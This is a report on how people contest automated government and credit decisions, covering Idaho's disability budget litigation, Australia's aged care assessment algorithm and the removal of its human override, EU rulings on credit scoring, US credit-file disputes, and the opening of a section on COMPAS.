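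In a paper given to the Idaho Legislature (2026), an Idaho official said the state was on course to finish in June 2022 until the claimants' lawyers raised new concerns that spring. In the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025), the judge accepted that nobody had foreseen the dispute over the manual and that the department had reasonably chosen the SIS-A. But he held the department in contempt because it had put off the new tool without asking him to extend the deadline.

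After more than thirteen years on *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the judge wrote that federal courts "aren't at their best when supervising complex settlement agreements". A court-appointed special master is now helping the two sides choose another tool. According to the ACLU of Idaho's page on the case, Idaho has yet to put a fair system in place. For many claimants, the most valuable result has been the protection of their old budgets, which works like a very long stay.

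These cases also need lawyers who can work for years without being paid by their clients. In Idaho, 16 people sued on behalf of about 3,600, and the judge ordered the state to pay $400,234 for the first four years of their lawyers' work. US civil rights law lets winning claimants recover such fees, but only after the lawyers have done the work. Legal aid organizations or nonprofit lawyers brought the Arkansas, Tennessee and South African cases, as Victoria Legal Aid did in *Amato*. The same faults may well exist where no such organization has looked, so the number of victories is a poor measure of how often wronged claimants get help.

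Settlements pay people sooner than a trial might, but they don't set a precedent. Idaho's agreement binds only Idaho, so another state can buy a similar tool without a court having decided how such tools should work. The Australian class actions over Robodebt also ended in settlements.

Michigan's claimants got both a precedent and a settlement, but it took seven years. They filed *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* in 2015, seeking money from the state for taking their property without due process. A lower court dismissed the case because it thought they had given notice of their claims too late, but the Michigan Supreme Court revived it in 2019. In July 2022, that court ruled four to three that people can sue the state for damages when it violates their due process rights under the Michigan constitution. The state agreed to pay $20 million three months later, nine years after the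 first MiDAS accusations.

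## Does a human reviewer make an automated decision contestable?

When Michigan checked its fraud accusations against unemployed workers, 85% of the fully automated findings were wrong, as were 44% of the findings in which a person had played some part. Involving a person may have prevented some mistakes, though clearly not enough, but the lower error rate may simply reflect staff handling different kinds of cases.

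In Australia's aged care system, a trained assessor meets the older person and an official approves the outcome, but the law no longer allows either of them to change the level of home care set by an algorithm.

### How the Integrated Assessment Tool works

Support at Home is an Australian program that pays for services such as nursing, cleaning and help with showering so that older people can keep living at home. An applicant answers questions from an assessor, who records the findings in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). The assessment can take up to three hours if the applicant's needs are complex, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, and assessors do about 24% of assessments by phone. An algorithm converts the answers into one of eight levels of ongoing support, and a separate algorithm determines how urgent the case is. An assessment delegate,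 who has the legal power to make the decision, then approves it.

The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), released under freedom of information law, describes three steps in setting the level of support. The algorithm identifies what the person can do, then how well her existing help meets her needs, and then any "compounding factors" that make her case more complex than those of similar people. The government's Aged Care Rules set out the first two steps, but they don't contain the regression equations (statistical formulas for weighing several factors at once) used in the third.

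The department objects to calling the tool AI and prefers "classification algorithm", according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks 'AI' v 'algorithm' rather than answer the question*. The distinction is fair, but it makes no difference to someone who thinks her level is wrong.

### How assessors lost the override

In May 2025 the department's guidance still allowed assessors to override the tool, but the manual for the new system, which began on 1 November 2025, forbade it. The software kept an override button, which assessors may use only to recommend residential care or short-term programs such as end-of-life care. The department said it would monitor use of the button and follow up with organizations whose staff used it for anything else.

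Officials told a Senate hearing that the government had decided in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget to remove the override. If so, the department was still offering assessors an override in its guidance about a year after that decision. Providers and assessors said they learned of the change only a few days before it took effect.

Researchers tested an early version of the algorithm in 2022 with actors playing older people, and assessors collected 22,002 real assessments in a national trial in 2023, so some critics' claim that nobody tried it out before its launch is only partly right. But assessors in the 2022 trial could override the tool, and the national trial was meant to collect data for refining the classification system. The consulting firm Taylor Fry reviewed the 2023 data mainly for use in a system that would run alongside human funding decisions. It advised that a classification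 system should normally operate for a while before it affects anyone's funding. Its review did not cover whether the system would work well enough to remove the human decision maker.

### Why correcting an input isn't enough

Suppose an assessor records that a woman can shower by herself when she needs help. If someone notices the wrong input in time, the assessor can correct it and run the algorithm again, and the woman may get a higher level of support.

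Now suppose every answer is right, but the woman's daughter, who does most of the caring, is moving overseas next month. If none of the scored questions covers this, the assessor can only write it in a free-text field, which the algorithm doesn't use. These notes help the assessor write a support plan, but the plan has to fit within the funding the algorithm has already set. Even if the assessor is certain that the funding is too low, there is no wrong answer for her to correct.

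At the Senate hearing, Senator David Pocock asked what the delegate was for if she couldn't override the tool. Julia Atkinson, a department official, replied that the delegate checks that the assessor has filled in the tool properly. On this account, the delegate decides to run the algorithm and confirms that the answers accurately describe the person, and the result follows automatically.

Since 29 June 2026, delegates have been able to send a completed assessment back before making a decision. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *What's New?* (2026) says the change is for fixing "administrative or data entry errors". Previously, the software locked an assessment once the assessor finalized it, so even an obvious mistake could force an older person to ask for a review. Kathy Eagar, a professor and prominent critic of the tool, called the change "a potential workaround" in The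 Medical Republic's *IAT 'fix' labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*.

She is right that it doesn't help the woman whose daughter is leaving. It may also tempt assessors to get around the rule. According to training materials, delegates can see both the original result and the revised one. An assessor who thinks someone needs more care could describe her as slightly frailer than she is until the level goes up. This would override the result in practice, but the decision record would contain a false description of the person instead of the assessor's real reason.

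### What happened to the people who asked for a review

An older person has 28 days to ask the department for an internal review of her classification. The department received 414 requests between 1 November 2025 and 23 January 2026 and had resolved two of them, according to *Aged care assessment failures escalate as review requests surge*, a press release from The Nationals, an opposition party. By the time of the Senate hearing, it had received around 800 requests and finished 181 reviews, changing the decision in 24 of those reviews (13%).

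The figures for early June are rather different. Liao, in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, reports 989 requests since November, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25 under the old system. That is about ten times as many per month. The department had finalized 606 of them:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Decision affirmed | 92 |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
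| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |
| Not accounted for | 65 |

The four published categories add up to only 541. The department changed its decision in 22% of the finalized cases, but in 59% of those where it either affirmed or changed the decision. The 59% figure is a better measure of how often the reviewers found something wrong, but, as with the reviews in Idaho, it probably overstates how often the tool is wrong in general. The withdrawals are also hard to interpret, since some people may have given up and others may have got what they wanted through a new assessment.

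In March the minister for aged care, Sam Rae, pointed to the low number of reviews as a sign that the tool was "doing a good job", according to HelloCare (2026). The department completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, so if assessments continued at that rate, fewer than one in a hundred people asked for a review. This isn't very reassuring, since few of the people billed under Robodebt appealed either.

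In Robodebt, the tribunal could reject income averaging because the legislation didn't allow it. Here, however, the department says that section 81-10 of the rules allows only the ongoing classification that the algorithm produces. An internal reviewer who accepts that reading can correct the findings about a person and apply the rules again, but can't award more just because the result seems clinically wrong. A merits review tribunal generally can't either, because it has to apply valid rules even if it disagrees with the outcome.

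A court could decide whether the rules themselves are valid. A lawyer might be able to base an argument on the missing regression equations, because the Aged Care Act requires delegates to classify people using methods that the rules prescribe.

### The argument for consistency

The department removed the override partly because it distrusted the old system's use of judgment. Greg Pugh, another official, told the Senate hearing that people with similar needs had received very different help depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Assessors approved roughly 20% to 25% of home care packages at level four, the highest level, but as many as 60% in some jurisdictions. People had also accumulated A$4 billion in unspent funding. Rae said waiting times for an assessment had fallen from as much as ten months to less than one.

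Differences that large probably can't all be due to differences in need, so some assessors were almost certainly too generous or too strict. The unspent money is weaker evidence, because people may leave funds unspent when they can't find a provider with available staff. Consistency also doesn't guarantee adequate funding. If the algorithm gives too little weight to dementia, everyone with dementia gets too little.

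Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* points out that no studies show how well these integrated assessments predict the services people need or how those people fare. It also argues that errors compound because the IAT combines 11 clinical tools. But random errors may partly cancel out, while a tendency to underestimate people's needs would not, and an override would be most useful for correcting that tendency.

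### What the Ombudsman recommended

The Commonwealth Ombudsman reported on the tool on 26 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably and hadn't adequately explained to the public how the inputs produce a result. The Ombudsman also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the Robodebt royal commission, which were to explain and open up algorithms and to establish a body to audit automated decisions.

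Before the launch, in an internal email of 19 October 2025, a department official wrote that independent experts could examine the algorithm because it "is not a black box model". The department didn't publish information about it until 6 October 2026. The Ombudsman, who said that without more transparency the tool was a "technological black box", welcomed the publication but said it was not yet clear whether outsiders could use the information to reproduce a result. Both descriptions can be true, because the equations may be simple enough for an expert to follow, but a person contesting her classification can't check them without seeing them.

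The Ombudsman did not test whether the classifications were clinically correct or count how many were wrong, so the report doesn't prove that the tool underfunds people. The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision if the result was clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests.

The opposition senator Anne Ruston had already introduced a bill along these lines. It would let assessors change the algorithm's result, require decision notices to explain how the tool was used, and let anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 ask for a reassessment if they thought the algorithm's result was wrong. *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that the Senate passed the bill on 2 July 2026, with only the governing Labor Party against. Labor also opposed the bill in the House of Representatives,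 where the party has a majority. Aged Care Insite quotes a Labor senator who feared that the bill would be "counter-productive".

Rae claimed that letting assessors override the tool would cost A$6 billion to A$11 billion and add about five months to waiting times. Egan calls these figures unsubstantiated. They also seem inconsistent with Rae's statement that the tool fails to capture the needs of only a "small number of people". If so, assessors should rarely need to override it, unless the government expects them to do so whenever a client is disappointed.

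The government's alternative is a review route for exceptional circumstances, which it expects to open in January 2027. Under the plan Rae described in July, a delegate could escalate a case to the System Governor, the head of the department, who could then use discretion. This would allow someone to correct a result for the first time since November 2025. But because the delegate escalates the case, an older person whose delegate sees nothing exceptional may get no further. Craig Gear, who runs the Older Persons Advocacy Network, called the idea sensible but said the appeal pathways needed clarifying. He also wants the process to take account of changes in a person's circumstances.

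The government has also commissioned an independent review of both algorithms, and plans to publish its report in the first half of 2027.

### Disability funding and the tribunal

The same problem affects the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for Australians with permanent and significant disabilities. Planners traditionally decided which supports were "reasonable and necessary" for each person, and the tribunal could make that judgment again for a disputed support. Amendments passed in 2024 provided for a different kind of plan, in which an assessor reports on the person's needs and the agency uses a set method to turn the report into a budget.

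A right to appeal against such a budget can be weaker than it sounds. If the assessor overlooked someone's need for help at night, the tribunal can disagree with that finding. If the assessor recorded the need correctly but the method allots too little money for it, the tribunal, much like an aged care delegate, still has to apply the method because it has the force of law. The tribunal can therefore change less when the law puts more of the decision into the method.

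The senators who examined the government's 2026 amendment bill disagreed about it. Ability News reports that the committee's interim report recommended passing the bill, with further clarifications and a plan for the reforms. The Coalition thought the bill was underdeveloped, the Greens wanted the government to withdraw it, and Pocock asked for more scrutiny.

### Do reviewers notice errors?

If Australia restored the override in aged care, delegates would still have to recognize a bad result. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the classic experiment on automation bias. Participants monitored instruments in a simulated flight, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to mention an event, the people using it responded 59% of the time, while people without an aid responded to the same events 97% of the time.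 Some participants also followed wrong instructions from the aid that contradicted the accurate instruments in front of them.

Experiments on public decisions have had more mixed results. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) describes three experiments in the Netherlands, which found that people were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than the same advice from a human expert. In one of them, though, people were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the person concerned. This did not recur among 1,345 civil servants, perhaps because the researchers surveyed them soon after the childcare benefits scandal had made discrimination by algorithm front-page news.

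For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make simulated hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. The professionals were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. A reviewer who sees one case at a time is unlikely to notice discrimination, because it shows up only when someone compares many cases.

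Reviewers do better when they have information that the algorithm lacks. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child abuse hotline see a risk score and decide whether to investigate. A technical fault once caused the software to show some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, although they didn't know about the fault. They could compare the scores with the caller's account and the family's records. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) found that the gap between the rates at which staff in the same county investigated Black and white children was 9%, when it would have been 20% if they had simply followed the algorithm.

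In a more recent field experiment, *Better Together?* (2025), Grimon and Mills randomly varied whether child protection workers could see a risk score. Fewer children later went to hospital with injuries when the workers had the score, even though the workers didn't follow it mechanically. This is encouraging, but those workers could decide what to do with the score. An aged care assessor also has information that the algorithm lacks, but currently can't use it to change the result.

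### When overrides make decisions worse

Overrides can also add mistakes. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 companies that used a job test to hire for low-skilled service work. Managers who more often hired against the test's recommendation had workers who, on average, left sooner.

Overrides can be biased as well. Kentucky told judges to release most low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail unless they gave a reason not to. Albright (2019), in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, found that judges were more likely to override this recommendation for Black defendants at moderate risk than for similar white defendants. So the Australian government is reasonably worried about giving discretion back to assessors. If assessors override more often for confident, well-informed families, some of the old inequality will return.

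This is a reason to record and check overrides, but not necessarily to ban them. Anyone who uses the IAT's override button is already asked to give a reason. The department could let assessors enter the level they would have chosen, even before it gives them power to award it, and then compare their levels with the algorithm's across regions and conditions. At the Senate hearing, officials couldn't say how often delegates had challenged the algorithm's outcome. Without such a record, neither side can show how many people the tool assesses wrongly or whether assessors would do better.

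In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that most rely on people to spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes, which people generally can't do well. Oversight can then make a faulty system look safe and shift the blame to the official who used it. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* describes a related problem, "agency laundering", in which an institution attributes a harmful choice to an algorithm, making it hard to tell who decided.

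Green proposes that before an agency relies on human oversight of an algorithm, it should have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the oversight works. This seems right as a condition for launching a system, but it doesn't remove the need for an override. The woman whose daughter is moving away needs a different decision now, however carefully the agency tested the tool.

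### What counts as meaningful involvement?

Under data protection guidelines that EU regulators adopted in 2018, human review of an automated decision must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

Uber drivers went to court after the company closed their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber replied that its staff, not its software, had made the decisions. A district court in Amsterdam accepted this in 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in 2023. Uber had not shown what its reviewers knew or how qualified they were, and the reviewers had not heard the drivers' side. The court concluded that the human involvement was little more than symbolic. In the decision that led to Uber's €825 million fine, the regulator also considered whether people had played a meaningful part.

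This approach is useful because the organization has to prove what its reviewers did. A driver can't know whether a reviewer in another country spent an hour or ten seconds on his file, but the company can produce its instructions, its training materials and the reviewer's notes.

Aged care assessors would do well on much of the European test, since they are trained and talk to the person for up to three hours. But neither they nor the delegates have authority to choose a different level of ongoing support, so their part in setting that level probably wouldn't count as meaningful. Australia has no general equivalent of Article 22, so an older person can't use that argument to get her classification changed.

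## How can a borrower challenge a credit score or an automated refusal?

Since the 1970s, American law has given borrowers a detailed procedure for correcting a credit file, but not much help if they object to how a lender or scoring company interprets it. Older Australians are in much the same position with aged care assessments. They can get a wrong answer corrected, but they can't change the result the algorithm produces from correct answers.

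Suppose a lender's scoring model rejects an application for a $12,000 car loan. The applicant's file at a credit bureau, a company that collects records of people's debts and sells them to lenders, shows an unpaid $640 phone bill that belongs to a stranger with a similar name. It also shows, correctly, that she opened three credit cards in the past year. She can prove that the phone bill isn't hers. Because the cards are real, she can only argue that the model gave them too much weight. She might say that she opened them to move an old debt to a lower interest rate.

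### What the refusal letter must contain

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a US lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses her, it must send an adverse action notice that either gives the main reasons or tells her that she can ask for them within 60 days. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires specific reasons, so a lender can't just say that she failed to reach a qualifying score.

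The reasons can still be very short. The regulation's official interpretations suggest that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. They don't require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the borrower, so "number of recent accounts" would be enough.

They also let lenders choose how to pick the main reasons. Suppose a scoring model gives points for each factor, and the applicant does badly on two of them:

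| Factor | Her points | Average for applicants who barely passed | Average for all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent accounts | 25 | 45 | 40 |
| Length of credit history | 20 | 35 | 40 |

Compared with people who barely passed, a refused applicant lost 20 points on recent accounts and 15 on credit history, so recent accounts are the main reason for the refusal. Compared with all applicants, she lost more points on credit history, so that becomes the main reason. The official interpretations allow both methods. In a model with dozens of factors, the choice of method can determine which ones appear in the refusal letter.

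If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) also requires it to name the bureau, disclose the score it used and the main factors behind it, and tell her that she has 60 days to request a free copy of her report and can dispute its contents. This lets her find the stranger's phone bill even if she hadn't suspected a mistake, whereas the people on the Dutch tax authority's blacklist would have had to suspect one first.

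### Does the guidance on complex models still stand?

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer lending, stated in *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) that lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit, even if their algorithms are too complex for them to identify any.

The CFPB issued a second circular in September 2023 about the sample form in Regulation B, which lists common reasons for a refusal. It warned lenders not to tick the nearest reason if the real one wasn't on the form. For example, if a lender cut someone's credit limit because of what she bought, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

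The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with a 2022 circular on how to investigate disputes about credit files. In its notice in the Federal Register (2025), the CFPB gave general reasons for withdrawing dozens of documents at once, including that it wanted to reduce the burden on companies and was cutting back its own enforcement. It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final".

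Lenders must still give specific reasons for a refusal. The National Consumer Law Center, a consumer advocacy group, points out that the withdrawal did not change the statutes, the regulations or their official interpretations, and that the CFPB did not criticize the content of any particular document (NCLC 2025). Under those interpretations, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually scored, even if an applicant wouldn't see how a factor relates to repaying a loan. A lender with an opaque model therefore has much the same legal duty as it had in 2023.

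A lender has less reason to fear the regulator, though. According to Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*, the CFPB has dismissed most of its enforcement actions since February 2025. Borrowers can still sue under ECOA, but if the lender gives a wrong reason that sounds plausible, they usually won't know it is wrong.

### How to dispute an entry in the file

The applicant can dispute the phone bill for free under the FCRA:

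1. She tells the bureau which entry is wrong and sends any evidence she has.
2. Within five business days, the bureau notifies the phone company that supplied the entry and passes on the relevant information.
3. The phone company investigates and reports back.
4. The bureau corrects or deletes the entry if it is inaccurate, incomplete or impossible to verify. It normally has 30 days from receiving the dispute, or up to 45 in some cases, such as when she sends more evidence along the way.
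5. The bureau sends her the result within five business days of finishing.

If the phone company doesn't reply in time, the bureau has to delete the entry. Robodebt, by contrast, raised a debt when the recipient didn't reply.

If the phone company insists that the bill is hers, she can add a short statement to her file or sue. She should complain to the bureau as well as the phone company, because she generally can't sue the phone company under the FCRA for a poor investigation unless the dispute reached it through a bureau. Some federal courts have excused bureaus from resolving disputes that depend on a legal question, such as whether a contract was valid.

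A successful dispute doesn't reverse the refusal. If she asks, the bureau must tell any lender that received her report in the past six months that it has deleted the entry, but the lender doesn't have to reconsider. She will probably have to apply again, and the car may no longer be available by then.

### What happens to disputes in practice

The best evidence on errors in credit reports is now old. For a study published in 2012, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) recruited 1,001 consumers whose credit scores resembled those of the population. Researchers reviewed each person's reports from the three national bureaus with them, helped those who found possible errors to file disputes, and compared the reports and scores before and after the disputes.

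About 26% of the participants found at least one potentially material error, and 21% got a bureau to change a report. The change affected the credit scores of 13%, and about 5% moved into a better risk category, which could have meant a cheaper car loan. The 21% isn't an exact error rate, because a bureau may delete a true entry that nobody verifies or keep a false one that its supplier confirms.

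The FTC's 2015 follow-up covered 121 participants whose disputes had not been fully resolved in their favor. Nearly 70% still believed that at least some of the disputed information was wrong, and half of those planned to give up the dispute.

More recent figures are harder to interpret. In a 2024 project by the magazine Consumer Reports, 44% of the volunteers who checked their credit reports found an error, but people who suspect a mistake are more likely to volunteer. The three bureaus reported giving relief in fewer than 2% of the 2021 complaints that the CFPB examined, down from almost 25% in 2019. The drop is large enough to be worrying, even though these were complaints to the regulator, not ordinary disputes, and the bureaus said that credit repair companies had sent many of them.

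The bureaus handle most disputes through e-OSCAR, a shared electronic system that reduces each complaint to a standard code, sometimes with a line or two of text. In 2012 the CFPB reported that the bureaus passed about 85% of disputed items to the companies that had supplied them, generally without people's supporting documents. The system has since allowed attachments, but a phone company can still "verify" a bill by checking that the entry matches the same company database that produced the mistake.

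In January 2025 the CFPB fined Equifax, one of the three bureaus, $15 million after finding that it had ignored evidence from consumers and let deleted errors reappear in their files. That month the CFPB also sued Experian, another of the bureaus, over similar conduct. Equifax was receiving about 765,000 disputes a month when it was fined. A 30-day deadline requires a bureau to answer, but it can also encourage the bureau to accept whatever the supplier says.

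### When the file is correct

The FCRA dispute process covers information in the file, not the score a company calculates from it. This can leave people without a remedy even when the score is plainly wrong. For about three weeks in the spring of 2022, a coding error caused Equifax to send lenders incorrect scores. Equifax said that nearly 300,000 people's scores were off by at least 25 points. It also said the error had not affected credit reports, so people who checked theirs would have found nothing to dispute.

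Once the phone bill is gone, a lender could refuse the car loan applicant again because of her three new cards. That reason is true, and the score may be calculated correctly. Stewart uses a similar example of an applicant refused for a short credit history and high debts. To contest the lender's judgment, the car loan applicant would need to test whether different facts would change the result and compare her treatment with that of similar applicants. An adverse action notice doesn't let her do either, but it is more useful for recourse, since she can learn from it to stop opening accounts.

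A borrower should ask the lender to have an employee review the application again. Some lenders will, though neither ECOA nor the FCRA requires it. ECOA forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race or sex. Borrowers have also used it to argue disparate impact, meaning that a neutral-looking rule harms a protected group without good reason. This is one of the few legal arguments a borrower can make against the model itself rather than the data in her file.

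The CFPB has now rejected that argument. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* explains that the agency asserts in a new version of Regulation B, in effect since 21 July 2026, that ECOA does not cover disparate impact. The new rule also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and restricts special lending programs for disadvantaged groups, but its main changes don't affect adverse action notices. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), it is unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB's reading of the Act.

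### When producing a score is itself the decision

In Germany, lenders often use a score from SCHUFA, a private credit bureau, to estimate whether an applicant will repay. In *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, the lawyer Beata Hubrig (2026) describes how the bank blamed SCHUFA's score when applicants challenged a refusal, while SCHUFA replied that it only supplied a number and the bank had decided.

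After a lender refused her a loan, a woman known in court as OQ asked SCHUFA for her data and for the deletion of entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU, 2023) ruled that calculating a credit score is an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if another company "draws strongly" on the score when deciding about a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. The CJEU reasoned that a narrower reading would leave a gap, because SCHUFA, the company that calculated the score, would not have to explain a calculation that didn't count as a decision, and the bank couldn't explain a calculation it had never seen.

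Under the ruling, a bureau may produce a score that lenders rely on this heavily only if one of the exceptions in Article 22 applies. It must also provide safeguards, including human intervention and a way to contest the score. But the applicant still had to show that the bank had relied on the score, without access to the bank's internal decision-making. German courts disagreed about how much she had to prove. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* reports that a Bamberg court accepted the commercial use of the score and letters from banks as evidence in March 2025, while several higher courts were stricter.

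On 21 October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice made it much easier to challenge a credit score. According to Pfitzer's *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (2026), an applicant now only has to show that SCHUFA sent a company her score and that the company made an adverse decision at around the same time. The court will then presume that the score was decisive, and SCHUFA has to rebut this. SCHUFA can't do so merely by pointing to banks' legal duty to assess creditworthiness themselves, because that duty doesn't show how much weight the score had in practice.

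### What the scoring company must explain

An Austrian customer known as CK tried to get a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. The operator refused because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she was not creditworthy enough. But the information the agency gave her showed very good credit. In October 2019 she won a ruling that the agency had not properly explained its assessment. The agency provided no further information, and the authority in charge of enforcing the ruling decided that the agency had already done enough.

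The dispute led to the CJEU's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), which interprets the GDPR phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved". The agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that CK can understand which of her data it used and how. The explanation is meant to let her contest the decision, so a complex formula or a list of every step in the calculation is not enough. The court suggested that a counterfactual explanation, which shows how different data would have changed the result, might be enough. If the real assessment differed from the one the agency had shown her, the agency would have to explain the difference.

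The agency can't refuse to answer just by claiming a trade secret. It has to show the information it claims is secret to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much CK may see. The CJEU also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access where it would reveal a business secret. This is a sensible compromise, but it requires someone to bring a case. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an Austrian court applied the judgment in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to provide a proper explanation.

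German courts have applied it to SCHUFA. In November 2025 the Wiesbaden court that had referred OQ's case found that SCHUFA had failed to explain a consumer's score of 85.96%, as PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports. In one of the cases before the Federal Court of Justice, a man's estimated probability of paying had ranged from 2.13% to 22.43% in scores sent to the same bank. SCHUFA had sent him a table that graded each type of data from "++" down to a minus sign, without explaining the differences.

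The court held that if a score counts as an automated decision, SCHUFA must provide more than a table like this. It must explain how it arrived at the grades, how it weighted the different types of data, and why the scores varied so much. But according to Pfitzer, the court found no right under the GDPR to information about how scientifically sound the scoring model is. A borrower can therefore learn that her new cards lowered her score without learning whether new cards predict default well.

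SCHUFA formally won the appeal. The Federal Court of Justice sent the case back because the lower court had ordered an explanation without establishing that the score had affected the man. Hubrig objects that people can now find out how SCHUFA weights their data only after they have lost a loan or a flat. She has a point, since someone about to look for a flat would like to know beforehand. But people can still see the data SCHUFA holds about them at any time and have errors corrected. The GDPR also lets them ask SCHUFA to restrict its use of a disputed entry while it checks that entry.

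### A human review by the lender

An applicant has rights against the company that calculates her score under the SCHUFA ruling, and against the lender under the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive. EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2225* (2023) shows that member states had to adopt national rules by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026. A new scoring provision in Germany's data protection act took effect on the same day.

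According to a European Parliament summary, Article 18 of the directive lets consumers obtain human intervention whenever a lender uses automated processing in assessing their creditworthiness. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 18 applies even if an employee takes a real part in the decision.

The consumer can ask the lender for a comprehensible explanation, give her own view, and request a review of the assessment and the decision. If the lender refuses her application, it must tell her that it used automated processing and how she can contest the result. The applicant with three new cards could explain that she had used them to refinance an old debt, and a person would have to consider her explanation, a right she does not have under American federal law.

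Article 18 provides only for an internal review. It doesn't require an independent reviewer, set a deadline or oblige the lender to change its decision. The directive generally forbids lending to someone assessed as unlikely to repay. It also excludes mortgages and most loans above €100,000. In a country that has not yet passed a law implementing the directive, a consumer generally can't enforce it directly against a private lender.

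The right has applied for about two weeks, so nobody knows how often a review will change a decision. Regulators could usefully record this from the start, along with the time each reviewer spends on a case. If almost no refusals are changed, the lenders' models may be very good, or the reviewers may just be confirming the result.

### What could a welfare agency copy?

Benefits offices could fairly easily adopt the American notice by naming every outside database they used in a refusal and offering a free copy of the entries. The South African grant applicant whose cousin sent her money for a funeral would then see which deposit had put her over the income limit.

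Benefit agencies could also copy the duties that credit rules place on companies that supply data. When a claimant disputes an employer's income figure, the agency could send the dispute to the employer and set a deadline for a reply. If the agency is demanding money back, it should drop any allegation that nobody verifies in time. This wouldn't work for every kind of data, because a claimant may need a disputed record to prove that she qualifies and could lose the benefit if the agency deleted it.

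Reviewers should not follow the credit bureaus' practice of working from a two-digit code instead of the claimant's documents, or of treating a data supplier's second check of its own database as an investigation.

However, a better process for disputing data would not have stopped Robodebt, because the error came from averaging people's income. A credit bureau's dispute procedure would have confirmed that the employer's income total was correct and left the false debt in place.

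Lenders can maintain a weak procedure for disputing the model partly because nobody has a general right to a loan. A refused borrower can also try another lender, although it may use the same credit bureau. A benefits claimant who meets the legal conditions is entitled to the money and has no other welfare agency to try. She needs a reviewer who can decide whether she qualifies, even when every entry in her file is correct.

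## What have defendants won against COMPAS and other algorithmic evidence?

Defendants who challenge algorithmic evidence have mostly won information about it, such as the answers behind a risk score or the source code of DNA software. Eric Loomis didn't win such information in the best-known case, which concerned a risk assessment tool called COMPAS. The court upheld his sentence but ordered written warnings for future judges.

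Like a borrower with a correct credit file, a defendant with a high risk score can usually check the facts that went into the score, but not the formula.

### How COMPAS produces a score

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, comes from the company Northpointe, now called equivant. Staff answer up to 137 questions about a person, using the person's criminal file and an interview. The questions cover topics such as past arrests, drug use, work, housing and friends' criminal records, but not race. Many of the answers are used in a separate assessment of what help the person needs, while the risk scores depend mainly on criminal history.

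Northpointe has published the inputs to its violence score: age, age at first arrest, history of violence, history of breaking supervision rules, and problems with education and work. The software multiplies each input by a secret weight, adds up the results, and compares the total with those of a norm group. This group is a large sample of people assessed earlier, which Northpointe has divided into ten equal parts.

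COMPAS scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. A man who scores 8 has a higher total than about 70% of the norm group, the people Northpointe compares him with. His score doesn't mean he has an 80% chance of reoffending. If Northpointe compared him with a group that had higher totals, his score would fall even though nothing about him had changed.

Northpointe designed COMPAS to help corrections departments place, supervise and treat offenders, and Wisconsin's department chose it for statewide use in 2012. Courts and agencies in the United States have also used it when deciding on pretrial release, sentences and parole.

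### What Loomis argued

Prosecutors in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the other charges, but the judge could still consider them.

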